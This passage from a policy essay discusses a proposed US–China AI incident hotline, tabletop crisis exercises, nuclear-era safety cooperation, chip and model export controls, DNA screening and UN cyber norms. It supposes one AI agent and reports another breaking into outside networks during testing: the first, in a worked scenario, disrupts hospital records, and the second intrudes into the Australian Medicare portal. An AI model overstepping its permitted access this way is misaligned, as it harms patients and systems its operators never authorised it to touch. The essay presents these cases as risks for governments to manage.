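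The difference in names is probably harmless. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text does not use the term. The channel needs a definition under either name, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting something could argue that an ordinary AI system was not "super intelligence".

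Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. His remarks describe American expectations, not an agreed text. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That would make the developer's country responsible for the warning, as in the nuclear notification convention.

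It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, which the Chinese account does not confirm. Five days after the meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had taken place or that the channel was working. The presidents are next expected to meet at the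 G20 summit in Miami in December.

The Shenzhen talks also took place during a dispute over chips. Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports just before the summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new restrictions to test the détente.

The main working parts of the channel are still undefined in public:

- The trigger. Neither text says what counts as an incident.
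- The staffing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would run the channel. Treasury has led on the American side, but a finance ministry is an odd place for a night desk that handles computer emergencies.
- The response time. Bessent said "promptly", which could mean an hour or a week.
- The duty to answer. Nothing public obliges the country that receives an alert, or a question, to reply.

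Chinese officials seem to know about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the November talks should define major risks and serious loss of control. It also calls for rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and on the consequences for a side that fails to report. This is more demanding than anything in Bessent's speech. A Chinese demand for penalties might be dropped in negotiation, but the rest of the list is sensible, and the two governments could agree on much of it without revealing secrets.

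### What happened when officials rehearsed

RAND Europe, a research institute, has tested how senior officials handle an AI emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

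The crisis came in two turns. In the first, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a national champion. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The ministers lost what leverage they had, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

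The players had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also lacked the technical capacity to assess the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks, which might be biased. They could not decide what to protect first because they did not know how exposed their own critical infrastructure was. Specific advice for the organisations in most danger seemed more useful to them than a general warning or silence.

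The players disagreed about whether to share threat information only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They also found that international negotiations were too slow to be useful once the crisis had begun.

Three exercises with at most 60 officials can't show which plan would work best. The participants also all belonged to the same government, so the exercises didn't test communication with a suspicious rival. The finding about thresholds is still persuasive, because officials on the same side had trouble with them even with a shared script and no real casualties, and two rival governments would probably have more trouble. The lack of technical capacity also matters for a crisis channel, because a government that cannot examine a model can only pass on what the company tells it.

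### A worked emergency

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese firm that hosts medical records for 40 hospitals. While searching for data, it changes some settings, and doctors at one hospital after another lose access to patient records. It is nine on Monday morning in Beijing and eight on Sunday evening in Washington. Chinese engineers can see that the commands come from rented servers in the United States. The American company hasn't noticed anything, and from Beijing this looks just like an attack.

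| | Must know | Must do | What no present arrangement covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour, Beijing | Whether patients are in danger and the failures are spreading | Move hospitals to paper records, block the servers, call Washington with their addresses | An agreed trigger for the call; a named official to take it |
| First hour, Washington | Who is renting the servers; whether an American agency is at work in the same network | Acknowledge the call; get the company to stop the agent and keep its logs | A time limit for answering; a clear federal power to order an immediate stop |
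| First day, Beijing | Whether the intrusion has really stopped; which other systems show signs of it | Warn other hospitals; hold off retaliation | An agreed pause while the other side investigates |
| First day, Washington | How the agent got in, what it changed, whether copies are still running | Send Beijing those details; warn any other country affected | A duty to give a foreign government technical details |
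| First week, Beijing | How many patients came to harm; whether the American account matches its own records | Restore the data; ask for any help it needs | Standing offers of expert help; rules for exchanging evidence |
| First week, Washington | Why the company's controls failed; whether other developers share the fault | Have the fault repaired; discuss compensation | A joint review; a procedure for claims |

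Some parts of a crisis channel already exist. Chinese and Californian reporting rules might apply, but the reports would go to domestic officials. National computer emergency teams can write to each other, and since 2024 the United Nations has kept a directory of government contacts for serious computer incidents. None of these arrangements requires anyone to reply outside working hours.

The delay in answering the call can matter more than anything the engineers do. Suppose the agent disables two hospitals an hour, Beijing needs one hour to notice, and Washington needs two hours after answering to find the company and stop the agent. If an official answers after one hour, the agent disables 2 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 8 hospitals. If the call goes unanswered for twelve hours, as in 2001, it disables 2 × (1 + 12 + 2) = 30. Blocking the servers would reduce both figures, unless the agent has other ways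 in.

The example is also easy because a single company can switch off the agent. If criminals had been running an open-weight model on stolen computers in five countries, Washington could have answered the call at once but would have had no way to switch the agent off. The call would still have helped rule out an American attack, if Beijing had believed Washington's answer.

### Deception and complacency

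Beijing would have reason to doubt a call saying that the attack was an accident, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The Moscow hotline has carried false statements. When President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops in, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government.

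How much a message should reassure depends on how hard it would be for an attacker to send. Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington would call with an explanation in 90% of accidents, and it would tell the same story after 80% of attacks. The probability of an accident, given the call, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

so the call has achieved almost nothing. Now suppose Washington also says that the agent will stop at two o'clock and names the changes it made, and Chinese engineers find that both statements are true. If an attacker would do this only 20% of the time, the probability of an accident rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. (An attacker who had already got what it wanted might stop more readily, which would lower the figure.) The objection is therefore a good reason to put checkable facts and actions into the plan, but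 a poor reason to have no channel.

Governments can also give away sensitive information through a crisis channel. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They meant this as an argument for talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. Alerts that describe the harm and not the model would reveal less. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests that cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

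The September summit gives some support to the complaint that a channel may replace prevention. Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A hotline is cheap and easy to publicize, so a government can point to it while leaving developers' safety practices unchanged. Chinese analysts have long made a related complaint about military crisis rules. They fear the rules would encourage American ships and aircraft to operate closer to China by making it safer to do so.

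The Moscow hotline did not have that effect in 1963. Less than seven weeks after agreeing to it, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Incident reports can also help prevention, because engineers learn from them what goes wrong. But nobody can use a channel to warn of something that hasn't been noticed, so even a perfectly staffed line to Canberra would have been useless in the first weeks after the Medicare breach.

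## Shared safety measures and export controls

A government that wants to prevent accidents abroad can help a rival keep its dangerous technology safe. It can also join other suppliers in withholding dangerous items from buyers it distrusts. The United States did both with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but its policy towards China today is mostly to withhold such items.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

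In December 1960, American congressmen touring NATO bases in Europe saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory were already working on a coded lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, which protects it against thieves, rebellious officers and allies acting alone. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

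US officials wanted the Soviet Union to copy American locks on nuclear weapons because an unlocked Soviet weapon also endangered Americans. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recount that the United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the warheads. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but outsiders can't tell how much the American example influenced them.

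The United States never repeated this with China or Pakistan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an explanation from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared the cases. A country can share a simple safety device by describing it, but sharing a complex one requires close technical work between the two sides, which takes a lot of trust because each may expose secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that American specialists already had a history of contact with their Soviet counterparts, but not with those in China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks, and Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden off switch.

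### Cooperative Threat Reduction

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new countries that could barely pay their soldiers. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling them, through what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. American contractors cut up missiles and submarines, and the programme paid for fences, alarms and railway wagons for moving warheads. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons in their territory.

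The Pentagon agency in charge kept a running tally, and the figures below are from its last update, as reported by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and in DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

| | Around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
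| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes | 194 | 194 | 100% |

The programme also destroyed about 4,100 tonnes of chemical weapons agent and improved security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites. The scorecard's percentages are higher, at 82% for warheads, because they measure progress against a 2018 target rather than the original stock.

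The programme deserves only part of the credit for these numbers. The START I treaty already required many of the missile cuts, though American money made them faster and safer. A deactivated warhead has not necessarily been destroyed, and Russia never let Americans watch it dismantle warheads. The security upgrades may have mattered more than the missile cuts, because the theft of a warhead was more likely in the 1990s than a Russian attack, but nobody can measure how many thefts they prevented.

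In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement behind the programme. It no longer needed the money and disliked giving foreigners access to its weapons sites. A narrower deal replaced the agreement in June 2013. In December 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia ended most of the remaining joint work on securing its nuclear material. The United States also opened a joint nuclear security centre with China outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official work between the two countries, according to NTI, an American organisation. NTI still brought experts from both countries together at the centre in July 2026.

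Fences and alarms keep working, at least for a while, after relations between countries worsen, which is a good reason to install them when the countries can cooperate.

### Which AI safety knowledge could rivals share?

Many AI safety methods make a model more useful, whereas a fence around a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. A state that shares AI safety methods may therefore strengthen a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety: the work may advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. RAND gives examples of safety methods with other uses, and the table combines the two analyses.

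| Knowledge | Benefit to safety | What else it could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and lessons from them | Others avoid the same mistake | Little, if the report describes the failure and not the model |
| Protocols, such as risk thresholds and rules for testing | Common minimum precautions | Little, though each side may push rules that suit its own companies |
| Ways to check claims about a model or data centre | Confidence that promises hold | Details of chips and security; a hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance |
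| Tests for dangerous skills | Warning before release | Exercises for training those same skills; what the testers know about weapons |
| Training on human ratings | Models that follow instructions | Models that are more useful, for whatever purpose the raters reward |
| Research into a model's inner workings | Evidence that a model is safe | Ideas for more efficient designs |

Bucknall and colleagues judge protocols and verification research to be easier subjects for cooperation than shared infrastructure or joint testing. RAND is more cautious and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters altogether. They disagree mainly about verification research. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce the danger of a hidden flaw by developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. However, inspectors would still see things in a data centre that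 its owner wants to keep secret.

Both analyses favour sharing protocols, and incident reporting looks like the best place to start. A warning to Chinese developers about the open internet connection behind the 2026 test break-ins would have been the closest equivalent to an early permissive action link, because it is easy to explain and reveals nothing about how to build a better model. Americans could also learn from China, whose AI rules have required incident reports for longer.

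RAND also raises the fear that kept the locks from Pakistan, which is that making a technology safer encourages countries to take more risks with it. Suppose a country runs an AI system in 100 power stations, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year, for an expected two failures. Borrowed safety methods cut the chance to 1%. If the government then trusts the system enough to install it in 300 stations, the expected number of failures rises to three. This is possible, but a government would need to see a big improvement in reliability before tripling its use of a system, and a list of past accidents would hardly improve reliability that much.

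Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but RAND argues that even a lead of months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a fair reason to withhold techniques that improve models, but a poor one for withholding a warning, because a developer who didn't receive it could have an accident in those months.

### How export controls work

Countries that make dangerous goods also cooperate to deny them to others. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states have joined since 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use technologies. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe its purpose as promoting openness about exports. It is not a treaty, and China is not a member. Suppose a German firm wants to sell a very precise machine tool, which can make parts for turbines or for missiles. The system works like this:

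1. The members agree on a common list, with technical thresholds such as the tool's accuracy, and each writes the list into its own law.
2. If the tool is on the list, the firm applies to the German licensing office. The other members have no vote on the licence.
3. The office checks the end use: who the buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the tool for. The buyer usually signs a statement, and officials may visit after delivery.
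4. If the office refuses, Germany reports the denial to the other members. Any member that then approves essentially the same sale within three years is supposed to tell the rest, but it remains free to approve.
5. When technology changes, the members revise the list, which requires consensus.

Export controls depend heavily on licensing offices. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy*, the U.S. government's tasks include helping partner countries improve their control systems and agreeing with them on how to verify end users.

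Members report denials to one another because a smuggler refused in one country can apply in another. Suppose a smuggler with a plausible front company can apply in ten countries, and each licensing office has a 5% chance of being fooled. If the offices judge independently and don't share refusals, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the first refusal alerts every office and they all act on it, the chance is 5%, because the smuggler has only one real attempt.

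### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

In 2012 researchers found European-made spyware on computers belonging to activists from Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. Wassenaar's members responded in December 2013 by adding an entry on "intrusion software" to their control list. They defined it as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and then takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The entry required a licence to export the tools for creating, delivering and controlling such software, and the technology for developing it. The intrusion software itself was exempt, so a traveller with an infected laptop committed no offence.

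Security researchers objected that this described their daily work. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and explains to the software's maker how the code works. If the maker is in another country, the explanation could count as an export of technology for developing intrusion software. When the US government published a draft of its national rule in 2015, Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. That year HP decided the legal position was too complicated and withdrew its support from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for finding flaws that manufacturers then fix.

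The objection was sound, since a delay in reporting a flaw leaves everyone exposed to it. The US government withdrew its draft and went back to the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

The entry probably did little to restrain the spyware trade. It made sales subject to government approval, but Israel, which is not a member but follows the list, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. Licensing also could not have stopped the WannaCry or NotPetya attacks, because both used a leaked tool.

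Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose consensus rule lets any member block changes to its control lists. Wasil and colleagues note that other states have accused Russia of unilaterally blocking updates. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia's partners in the arrangement have been restricting exports to Russia, so it has little reason to help them. These partners have worked around the problem by adopting matching national controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024, for instance, the United States imposed controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, with easier terms for countries that had done the same. This approach works as long as the main suppliers agree, but it gives up whatever influence the common list had over Russia's own exports.

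### American controls on AI chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China largely on its own, with a rule dated 7 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The bureau is the Commerce Department's export control office. Its rules apply to many factories abroad because nearly all such chips contain American technology.

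Chinese companies can use chips located outside China by renting computing time over the internet, for example from a data centre in Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, supplied Chinese companies this way from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the firm in June 2025.

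On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect three days later. The department issued it as an "interim final" rule, which allowed it to skip the usual comment period beforehand (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the seller knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and one that already serves them must get a licence within 90 days.

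Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores about 15,800:

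12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so this is a low threshold. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. A provider could stay below the threshold by splitting customers among separate sites, but these would be awkward for a large training run.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the required reports are made.

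The United States still allows some chip sales to China. Conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026) limit shipments of an approved chip to half the volume sold for use in the United States and require the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the H200 is the most advanced chip China may buy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported few orders.

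Compared with Wassenaar, the American system has a list, licences and end-use checks but no common decision. That makes it fast: a rule took effect within three days of its release, where the intrusion software entry needed years. The weakness is that other countries have not agreed to it and may enforce it half-heartedly. The department has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. Chip controls also leave the other sources of progress alone. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that AI would go on improving through better algorithms and data if states controlled only compute. (Counting chips to check compliance with a treaty is a separate use of the same bottleneck.)

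### Published model weights

Chips are easier to control than models because customs officers can find a physical object. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that, according to Hogan Lovells, created new worldwide controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and a November 2026 rule removed the classification for model weights from the export list.

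Even the Biden rule exempted weights that a developer had published. Export laws generally do not cover public information, and Wassenaar's lists also exclude software and technology in the public domain. Besides free speech, there is a practical reason for this: licensing requires an identifiable buyer whose plans an official can check, but anyone may download a published model, copy it and pass it on. Perversely, a developer may need permission to send weights to one careful laboratory abroad but not to publish them to the whole world.

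China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) explains that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

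Simplified licensing for open-source exports matters because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Its effect depends on whether officials review models before release, the only time a refusal could still work. A form that companies fill in afterwards would change little. The ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse.

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and whose weights became public on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cut the improvement from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

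That is a real sacrifice for a company whose customers compare test scores, and no government had required it. But the model still passes four-fifths of the test. The small drop is unsurprising because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing material before training should be harder to undo than teaching a finished model to refuse, since a criminal would have to supply the missing knowledge. But collections of hacking techniques are easy to find, and anyone with the weights can train the model further on them. The method may work better for biology, where less of the dangerous knowledge follows from general skill.

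### Screening orders for DNA

Biology has a checkpoint that published models lack, because someone who learns from a computer how to make a virus still needs the physical material. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it from a sequence the customer sends. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered by mail.

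Careful suppliers of synthetic DNA use software to compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and their staff check who the customer is and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of the largest companies, has applied a common screening procedure since 2009. The procedure resembles an export control regime run by companies, but it also covers domestic orders, which a border check would miss.

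Screening is voluntary in most of the world and has failed when tested. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. A buyer needs only one careless supplier, or several who each sell a harmless-looking piece. As with export licences, a refusal protects everyone only if other suppliers hear about it. Companies are reluctant to share their customers' names with competitors, so governments would probably have to require the sharing or run the system themselves. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework under which federally funded scientists would buy only from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 sent it back for revision.

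AI makes screening harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that their sequences no longer resembled known ones, and that screening software missed many of the redesigned toxins. Before publishing, the team privately told the software's makers, whose repaired versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, though the remaining 3% may still be enough for a skilled attacker. Competing companies adopted this shared safety measure within months, without negotiation between governments.

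### Are export controls rivalry presented as safety?

Chinese officials have long accused Washington of using security as an excuse to hold back their economy. American statements lend the charge some support. ABC News describes the chip ban as an effort to keep an edge in the competition for AI predominance. Under the November rule, whether a customer needs a licence depends on where it has its headquarters, not on how carefully it tests its models. A cautious Chinese company in Malaysia therefore needs a licence that a reckless American one does not. The 50% cap on sales to China looks like protection for American buyers, since the danger of a chip does not depend on how many Americans have bought one. When Trump was asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, he suggested that its secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. That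 would be hard to defend as a reason to delay enforcing a safety rule.

Developing countries have argued for decades that export controls conflict with their right to peaceful technology under the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that a club of technologically advanced states risks deepening global inequality, as critics have said of the nuclear regime.

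An export control can reduce danger whatever the motives behind it. The November rule cites weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disruptive cyberattacks, which are real risks. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products and posts for users, because they do not pose the same threat. A government that only wanted to damage Chinese business would be unlikely to exempt online retailers and social media companies. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that criminals are using in cyberattacks.

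His argument is reasonable for attacks, where better defences can protect a country, but it barely applies to accidents. Denying chips to a Chinese laboratory may delay its development of a dangerous model, but gives it no reason to be more careful once it has one. If the leading side uses the delay to move faster, nobody is safer. The delay will also shrink as China builds its own chips. Bessent attributes the few H200 orders to that effort, though he thinks China is probably many years behind.

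American officials could make their claim that export controls serve safety more believable without giving up the controls. They have promised to review licence applications for data centres case by case, so they could favour applicants whose customers report incidents and test their models before release. Chinese developers would then benefit from being careful. Washington would have to accept that a careful competitor might also be a stronger one, and it has shown no sign so far that it would accept this.

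Export controls can also hinder the sharing of safety information. Academics who work with colleagues in a rival country may have to check their subject against the American control list, and a cautious university lawyer may advise against sending a warning that the rules would have allowed. Wassenaar's members faced this problem with their controls on intrusion software and belatedly solved it by exempting vulnerability reports and incident response. Governments now writing controls on AI could include a similar exemption for incident reports and safety warnings from the start.

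## Norms for cyber operations and military AI

Export controls limit what a state can buy. Governments also want to limit how rivals use technology they already have, and when governments cannot agree on a treaty, they usually settle for a norm. No court enforces norms, so they depend on reputation and pressure.

For norms to work, states must declare what they expect of one another and agree on what the words mean, so that most of them would recognise the same act as a breach. When a breach occurs, someone must publicly name the culprit, with enough evidence to be believed. Other states must then penalise the culprit through sanctions, expulsions, lost business or at least embarrassment.

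A failure at any of these points leaves the culprit unpunished. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after a breach there is a 70% chance that most governments agree it broke the norm, a 50% chance that they then name the culprit, and a 40% chance that they then impose a real penalty. The chance that the culprit is penalized is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 14%. A government that cared only about gains and losses would obey the norm only if the penalty were more than seven times the gain from breaking it (1 / 0.14 ≈ 7.1). This calculation leaves out governments that follow a norm from habit or because they want others to follow it.

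### The eleven UN norms

In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the American, Russian and Chinese ones, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for what states do in cyberspace. Some ask for good housekeeping, such as protecting one's own infrastructure and reporting software flaws responsibly. Three deal directly with harm to other countries:

- A state "should not conduct or knowingly support" cyber activity, "contrary to its obligations under international law", that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use and operation "to provide services to the public".
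- States "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" carried out with information technology.
- A state should not harm "the information systems of the authorized emergency response teams" of another state, meaning the specialists who repair networks after an attack. Nor should it use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.

The infrastructure norm can be interpreted in many ways. Each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical, and Russia could argue that it never intended NotPetya's damage to foreign shipping and drug companies. The norm also refers to international law, but most governments have not explained how they think that law applies in cyberspace. Only 37 states, about a fifth of the UN's members, have published a position (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse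 voices*), though the African Union also adopted a joint position in 2024.

The norms also barely cover accidents. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal probably breached none of them, since the US government did not run the agent and nothing suggests it knew about the intrusion. Much of what Danzig calls loss of control falls outside the norms because their wording relies on "knowingly" and "intentionally".

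### How states behaved afterwards

On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

| Operation | Harm | Who blamed whom, and when | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Power cuts of up to six hours | Ukraine blamed Russia within days; the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020 | Criminal charges that have not led to a trial |
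| WannaCry, May 2017 | Thousands of cancelled appointments at British hospitals, among much else | The United States and allies blamed North Korea seven months later | Charges against a programmer; American and EU sanctions |
| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems disabled across Europe as Russia invaded Ukraine | The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia after 11 weeks | Condemnation, on top of sanctions already in force over the invasion |
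| Albanian government services, July 2022 | Many online public services unavailable | Albania blamed Iran in under eight weeks | Albania expelled Iran's diplomats; the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry |

Governments have become much quicker at naming culprits, but the penalties have stayed small. The EU imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, on six people and three organisations, for WannaCry, NotPetya and two other operations. Travel bans and frozen bank accounts are small penalties compared with the damage, which the White House put at $10 billion for NotPetya alone. Albania went furthest, becoming the first country to break off diplomatic relations over a cyberattack, but within days another attack hit its border police computers.

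The norm about territory had one brief success. In May 2021 criminals believed to be in Russia forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. President Biden raised the matter with President Putin the next month and gave him a list of 16 sectors that should be off limits. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 suspected members of a ransomware gang at Washington's request. It invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation ended. Biden's direct pressure probably did more here than the UN text, but he could appeal to an expectation in that text that Russia had already accepted.

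States have also found ways to prepare for attacks without clearly breaching any norm. The infrastructure norm covers damage and impairment, but not gaining access to a network and leaving it intact. In February 2024, American and allied agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years so that they could disrupt them in a conflict. China denies this. In 2019, the New York Times reported that the United States had put code into Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied. Danzig, as noted earlier, now sees planted exploits as a useful deterrent.

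This record is biased against norms because it includes breaches but not decisions to refrain from attacking. No publicly known cyber operation has caused mass deaths in peacetime. The norms may have helped prevent one, but so may fear of retaliation or the difficulty of such an attack, and nobody has found a good way to separate these effects. There is fairly good evidence that the norms gave governments common terms for making accusations, but little evidence that they stopped anyone who badly wanted to attack.

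### A permanent forum and a directory

Until recently, the UN discussed cyber norms in temporary groups. In July 2025, after four years of talks, the last of these groups agreed by consensus to create a permanent body, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism (Meyer, 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). Meyer thinks that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the making of norms.

The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weak defences. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* reports that the mechanism will hold a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, starting in 2030. The first full plenary took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, under Egriselda López of El Salvador. Australia and Egypt lead a working group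 on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead one on building countries' capacities. Both groups will first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

As of early December, the mechanism has held one week of substantive talks and produced no new rules. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes disputes over procedure, including objections by some states to letting particular outside organisations take part. Many delegations called AI a force multiplier for attackers, but there were also requests not to duplicate other UN talks on AI governance. Avoiding duplication is a reasonable way to save time, but it could mean that none of these talks properly covers AI agents that attack foreign networks.

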